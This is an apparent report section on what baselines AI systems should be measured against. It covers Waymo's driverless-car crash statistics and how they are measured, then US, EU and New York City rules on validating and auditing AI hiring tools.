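### Which driver?

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with the incumbent process, which is all human drivers in the same places, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury. The 95% reduction means about 3 serious-injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58.

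| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Waymo has more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its reduction relative to human drivers is larger in San Francisco because the human rate there is more than three times Phoenix's. As with weak hiring interviews, an AI system looks better when compared with a poor incumbent, although harder streets also explain part of the difference between the cities.

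Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human-driver bar "way too low". British law sets a higher bar. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads safer than they would otherwise be. The first aim excludes the worst drivers from the baseline, and the second uses the status quo as the baseline.

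Suppose, for illustration, that impaired or distracted driving accounts for 5% of miles and 30% of injury crashes. All other driving then accounts for 95% of miles and 70% of injury crashes, so its crash rate is 26% below the average. A car with a crash rate 20% below the average would be safer than the status quo but not as safe as a careful driver. Waymo's 82% reduction would beat both.

A careful driver's crash rate is hard to measure because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo gives this as its reason for not publishing such a rate. It does compare its cars' ability to avoid collisions with that of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger.

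The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found a better baseline it could measure. It counted insurance claims, which do not depend on whether anyone called the police. It compared Waymo with all drivers and with people driving recent cars with driver assistance. The second group is a best-alternative baseline, because a city that wanted fewer crashes could encourage people to buy such cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results for 25.3 million miles.

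| Baseline | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of recent cars with driver assistance | 86% | 90% |

These figures imply that the recent cars had roughly 15% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, but Waymo's lead is so large that this stricter baseline barely reduces it.

A passenger's most likely alternative to a driverless car is a taxi or ride-hailing car with a human driver. Waymo argues that public data on those drivers are too thin for a full comparison. In 2024, Chen and Shladover compared crash rates for Uber drivers and driverless cars in San Francisco, so a comparison is possible in at least one city.

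### Matching roads and counting crashes

Crashes are reported more fully for driverless cars than for human drivers. Federal rules require driverless-car operators to report even minor contact, while Waymo cites government estimates that 60% of human drivers' property-damage crashes and 32% of their injury crashes go unreported to police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

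Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones people would ordinarily have reported to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that only 22% qualified, and that the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other operator's mileage was available. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68% lower overall than that of human drivers, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA notes that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency in what counts as reportable.

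The result depends on that judgement. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used an AI model to apply a similar test and counted 26.8% of the crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If the additional crashes were spread evenly across operators, Waymo's overall reduction would fall from 68% to about 60%.

Jang identifies two other distortions. Counting towed cars exaggerates the severity of crashes involving driverless or supervised cars, since operators often tow a car simply because it cannot resume driving itself. In federal records covering all operators, the driverless or supervised car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, and the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Empty cars make driverless crashes look less severe, because there is nobody inside to hurt, and about half of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Among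 crashes that met a severity threshold, 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. The driverless figure rose to 44% when a passenger was on board, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

Waymo's injury figures probably benefit from its cars sometimes driving empty, although the benefit is partly real because a crash with an empty car hurts fewer people. Data on which vehicle hit the other avoid this problem. The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* found that, per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often than human-driven cars.

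To compare its cars with human drivers on similar roads, Waymo uses crash records from the counties where it operates, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It cannot yet match the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Its cities also get little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that its cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. A regulator could therefore approve the cars for those streets without learning much about how safe they would be on others. Americans die in crashes at a rate of slightly more than one per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles is too few to compare death rates with any confidence.

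### What carries over to hiring

Hiring differs from the other two fields mainly in how soon and how clearly outcomes appear.

| | Breast screening | Driving | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cancer | Crash | Supervisor's rating |
| When it appears | Within about two years | At once | Months or years after hiring |
| Whose outcome is on record | Nearly everyone screened | Nearly all driverless cars' crashes, fewer of human drivers' | Only the people hired |

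A cancer that screening misses is usually found later, so the Swedish researchers could count the errors on both sides. Employers can't count the good applicants they rejected, and how well an employee is doing is much more open to dispute among supervisors than whether an airbag deployed is among drivers. A gate for a hiring tool therefore needs more people, better measures of performance and more time than one based on crash counts.

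The choice of baseline also matters more in hiring because the differences between methods are smaller. Waymo outperforms both the average driver and drivers of newer, safer cars, whereas the hypothetical screener beats unstructured interviews but loses to structured ones.

Medicine's rule about the best proven treatment applies only partly to hiring. One reason for the rule is to protect patients who would be sicker without that treatment. In a hiring trial there are 100 jobs whichever method the employer uses, so a weaker method changes who gets them and reduces the employer's output somewhat. Comparing a tool with random selection is therefore easier to defend than withholding a medicine, provided applicants are not worse off for taking part. The other reason, that doctors need to know whether to switch from their current treatment, applies fully to employers.

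Employers could copy the crash reporting system more directly. Operators of driverless cars must report their crashes to one federal database, and outsiders such as IIHS and Jang can check the companies' claims against it. Hiring tools have no comparable record. One employer with 100 hires a year can't tell whether the screener's validity differs from a structured interview's, but a vendor with 150 clients could collect enough ratings in a year if the clients agreed on a common rating form and recorded how applicants scored on the method they used before.

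## What comparison does the law require?

In American employment law, the main comparison is between groups of applicants. A court considers whether another method would have been better only if the employer's method screens out one group more than another. No major rule on hiring tools in the United States or the European Union uses the employer's current process as the standard.

### Disparate impact

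Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice screens out one group more than another without a good enough reason.

The Supreme Court established the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for employment. Both requirements had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to success in the job. The company lost, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

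In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Court made these cases easier for employers to win. An employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the claimant had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in 1991. A case now has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

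| What the court must find | Who must prove it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparate impact | Claimant | How other groups fare |
| The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Employer | Chance, in effect |
| The employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact | Claimant | Another selection method |

The baseline for the employer's defence is chance, because the employer must show a real connection between the method and the job but does not have to show that the method beats the one it replaced. Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", so lawyers argue about how strong the connection must be. An employer that switched from interviews with a validity of .19 to a screener with a validity of .10 might still have a defence if it had enough records to show that the .10 was not due to chance.

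The old process can still matter, because a claimant can propose it as the alternative. The employer would have difficulty arguing that it was unavailable, because the employer had just used it. But if the old process was the hypothetical employer's unstructured interviews, the employer could reply that they predict performance less well than the screener.

### How good must the alternative be?

According to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the alternative is an available practice that has less disparate impact and serves the employer's legitimate needs. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the test more strictly, requiring the alternative to be equally effective after taking cost and other burdens into account.

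The statute does not contain the words "equally effective". The Office takes them from *Wards Cove* and adds them in brackets when it quotes the text. The 1991 Act ties the meaning of "alternative employment practice" to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided that case. A claimant can therefore argue that Congress deliberately left out the stricter wording. The government can answer that *Wards Cove* was quoting a 1988 opinion, though only a plurality of the justices joined that opinion.

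Suppose an employer uses a cognitive test to hire, and a rejected Black applicant sues. The table shows two alternatives the applicant might propose. The ratios assume the average score gaps between Black and White applicants and a cut-off at which the employer hires 20% of White applicants.

| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, 2022 estimate | Ratio of hiring rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive test | .51 | .31 | .26 |
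| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .71 |
| Biographical questionnaire | .35 | .38 | .60 |

In 2021 the employer could have said that the questionnaire predicted much less well than its test, but since 2022 the applicant has been able to cite research that ranks the questionnaire higher. The research averages would not settle the case, because the court would want evidence about this job, but they affect which alternatives look credible.

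The structured interview is the stronger proposal on both validity and impact, so the employer's best argument against it is cost. Interviewing 500 applicants would take its managers about 1,000 hours, and on the Office's reading that time counts against the interview even though it predicts better.

The wording matters more when the employer uses both methods. Dropping the test would double the number of Black applicants hired and lower the average performance of those hired by only .04 of a standard deviation, or about 1% of output. The interview alone would very likely serve the employer's legitimate needs, but the employer could argue that it is not *equally* effective.

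### What the 1978 Guidelines add

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, a hiring method with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or meets certain other conditions (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

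Under the Guidelines, an employer can use three kinds of evidence to show that a test is valid. Criterion-related validity is a correlation between scores and performance on important parts of the job. Content validity means the test samples the job, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct validity means the test measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job. An AI résumé screener would usually need criterion-related evidence, because a résumé is not a sample of the job.

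A criterion-related study should normally find a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level. With ordinary supervisors' ratings, that takes about 143 hires for a screener with a validity of .30, so small employers often have to rely on the vendor's evidence or studies done elsewhere. The employer must also report any adjustment for unreliable ratings or range restriction, which is useful because an observed correlation of .20 can become .26 or .40, depending on the corrections.

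The Guidelines also require a search for alternatives. If two available methods are "substantially equally valid" and both serve the employer's needs, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. Anyone running a validity study should include suitable alternatives in the investigation. DCI Consulting notes in *UGESP Series Post 5 Suitable Alternatives and Reasonable Effort* that an employer should also look into any alternative that somebody brings to its attention, provided the alternative seems to screen out fewer people from the affected group and substantial evidence from comparable workplaces shows that it is valid for that job.

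This is the closest American hiring law comes to using the best validated alternative as a baseline, but its purpose is to reduce impact, so an employer does not have to switch to a more accurate method with the same impact. The Guidelines also give no figure for "substantially equally valid". Distinguishing a validity of .30 from one of .42 takes about 1,650 people split between two separate groups, so few employers could prove such a difference.

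Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an employer need not validate a method that has no adverse impact. The invented screener would be exempt if its score gap between groups were only .10 of a standard deviation, because the resulting ratio of .87 is above the usual benchmark of .80. A screener with the same gap and a validity of .02 would also be exempt. Employers would have had to produce evidence of validity for the roughly one-tenth of pymetrics positions that fell significantly below the benchmark.

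### The Justice Department's opinion

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that the agency's reading of Title VII was unconstitutional. The Office argues that nearly every hiring method affects some group more than another. It says that if those differences alone made employers liable, they would protect themselves by hiring to match racial proportions, and the Constitution forbids the government to pressure them to do so.

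The Office's example is *Ricci*. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam on which White firefighters had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for its fear.

To avoid such results, the Office treats disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination. It therefore presumes that selection procedures, such as aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation, are job-related. In its view, only a practice with no plausible connection to the job could make an employer liable. The Office also calls the Guidelines' validation rules unlawful, pointing out that they list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone.

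On this reading, an employer no longer has to show that its method beats chance. The opinion does not mention AI, but its presumption seems broad enough to cover a résumé screener. Laya, the model whose shortlists could not be distinguished from random ones, compares résumés with job descriptions, which is plausibly job-related even if its scores turn out to be noise.

The opinion also makes the alternatives test much harder for claimants. If the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is "reasonably debatable", the employer's own assessment stands. Published estimates for cognitive tests range from .22 to .51, and researchers still disagree about them. An employer could cite that disagreement as its defence, whichever side is right.

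Two parts of the opinion are hard to reconcile with the law it interprets. It presumes that aptitude tests and high school requirements are job-related, yet the company in *Griggs* lost over those same requirements. The Office replies that *Griggs* carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect. That may explain the outcome, but the Court's stated reason was that Congress had targeted the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives. Congress also put the burden of proving job-relatedness on employers in 1991, and a strong presumption shifts much of that burden back to claimants. The Office defends its reading as the way to keep the statute constitutional, so its case depends on whether courts accept the constitutional argument.

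### Has the EEOC repealed the Guidelines?

As of the latest report, the EEOC had not completed the repeal. Its regulatory agenda, described in the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. By late October the Commission had sent the repeal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On that timetable, the Guidelines remain in effect at least until January 2027.

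The repeal would cover the Guidelines' interpretation of the law. The EEOC listed the record-keeping requirements separately, as a proposal that must go through public comment. The EEOC says its repeal would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

One other agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the rules for federal hiring, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. Its interim rule, issued on 31 July, took effect on publication, with 60 days for comment. OPM still requires employment practices to be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job. Federal agencies therefore still need to connect a hiring tool with the work, though without the Guidelines' detailed method for showing the connection.

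Title VII has not changed. Private claimants and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact cases, and the employer must still defend its method. The National Law Review notes that employers would keep the business-necessity defence but lose the official method that courts had long accepted for proving it. Judges may keep using that method's principles after the repeal, so an employer that throws away its validation records could later need them in court.

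### Objections from former officials

On 1 July a group of former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. The law firm Husch Blackwell summarises it in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). (The guidance in that title concerns affirmative action and is separate from the Uniform Guidelines.)

The former officials argue that Title VII has always covered more than intentional discrimination, since its 1964 text also bans practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They say the presumption of job-relatedness contradicts both the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions. They also object that the Office relies heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined.

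They are particularly worried that the opinion would let employers use AI screening tools that nobody has properly tested against the requirements of the job. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, adds that these tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. She thinks the old legal test still suits AI tools, because a court can check whether a tool's score measures what the job requires, just as it can for a written exam.

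Husch Blackwell advises employers to keep following the established framework, because the opinion does not amend the statute or bind the federal courts. This is sensible advice for a deployment gate too, because an employer needs much the same evidence to decide whether a tool is worth buying as it would need to support a defence under the Guidelines.

### Federal agencies' own use of AI

Agencies that use AI themselves follow memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, covered AI that affects people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment that stated the expected benefit, preferably as a measurable result such as lower costs or shorter waiting times. If the agency could not quantify the benefit, its analysis was supposed to show that AI suited the task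 better than alternative strategies.

That instruction sets a best-alternative baseline but applies it to benefits that an agency cannot quantify. An agency that could measure a benefit such as shorter queues might reasonably have concluded that it did not need the comparison. The memorandum also told agencies not to use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, a test that does not involve any alternative to the system.

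OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memorandum has a single category of "high-impact" AI, for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must still test these systems before deployment and document their intended purpose and expected benefit.

Neither memorandum requires an agency to test the AI against the best alternative and show that the AI performs better. Suppose an AI screener cuts the time an agency takes to fill a job from 100 days to 70. The agency can record a benefit of 30 days. To learn whether it needed AI for this, it would also have to try an alternative, such as a shorter application form scored by adding up a few answers.

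### The EU's "appropriate level of accuracy"

The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. It does not specify a numerical threshold or a baseline for comparison.

Other articles fill part of the gap. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must test them against metrics and thresholds that are defined in advance and suit the intended purpose. They must also state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. For hiring tools, the provider normally checks its own compliance, so the same company chooses the pass mark, runs the test and declares the result.

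The Act comes closest to setting a baseline when it requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art in AI, which is a comparison with other AI systems. A résumé screener could match the best screeners on the market and still predict job performance less well than a structured interview. A provider could also report accuracy as agreement with recruiters, so an employer that reads "85% accurate" in the instructions needs to find out what that figure measures.

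These duties were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, moves to 2 August 2028.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since it began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

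The auditor compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's adverse impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor calculates the ratio from the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

The audit does not involve job performance. Suppose a tool scores 300 men and 200 women, and 165 of the men and 85 of the women score above the median.

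| | Men above the median | Women above the median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's real scores | 55% | 42.5% | .77 |
| The same scores, dealt out at random | about 50% | about 50% | about 1.00 |

Assigning scores at random would destroy their ability to predict performance, but it would improve the audit result. An auditor who followed the law exactly would have no reason to notice the loss.

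Comparing scores at the median can also understate the gaps that matter to applicants. If equal numbers of Black and White applicants took a cognitive test and their scores differed by the average gap, about 35% of the Black applicants and 65% of the White applicants would score above the median. The ratio of those rates is .53, about twice the .26 that results when an employer hires only from the top.
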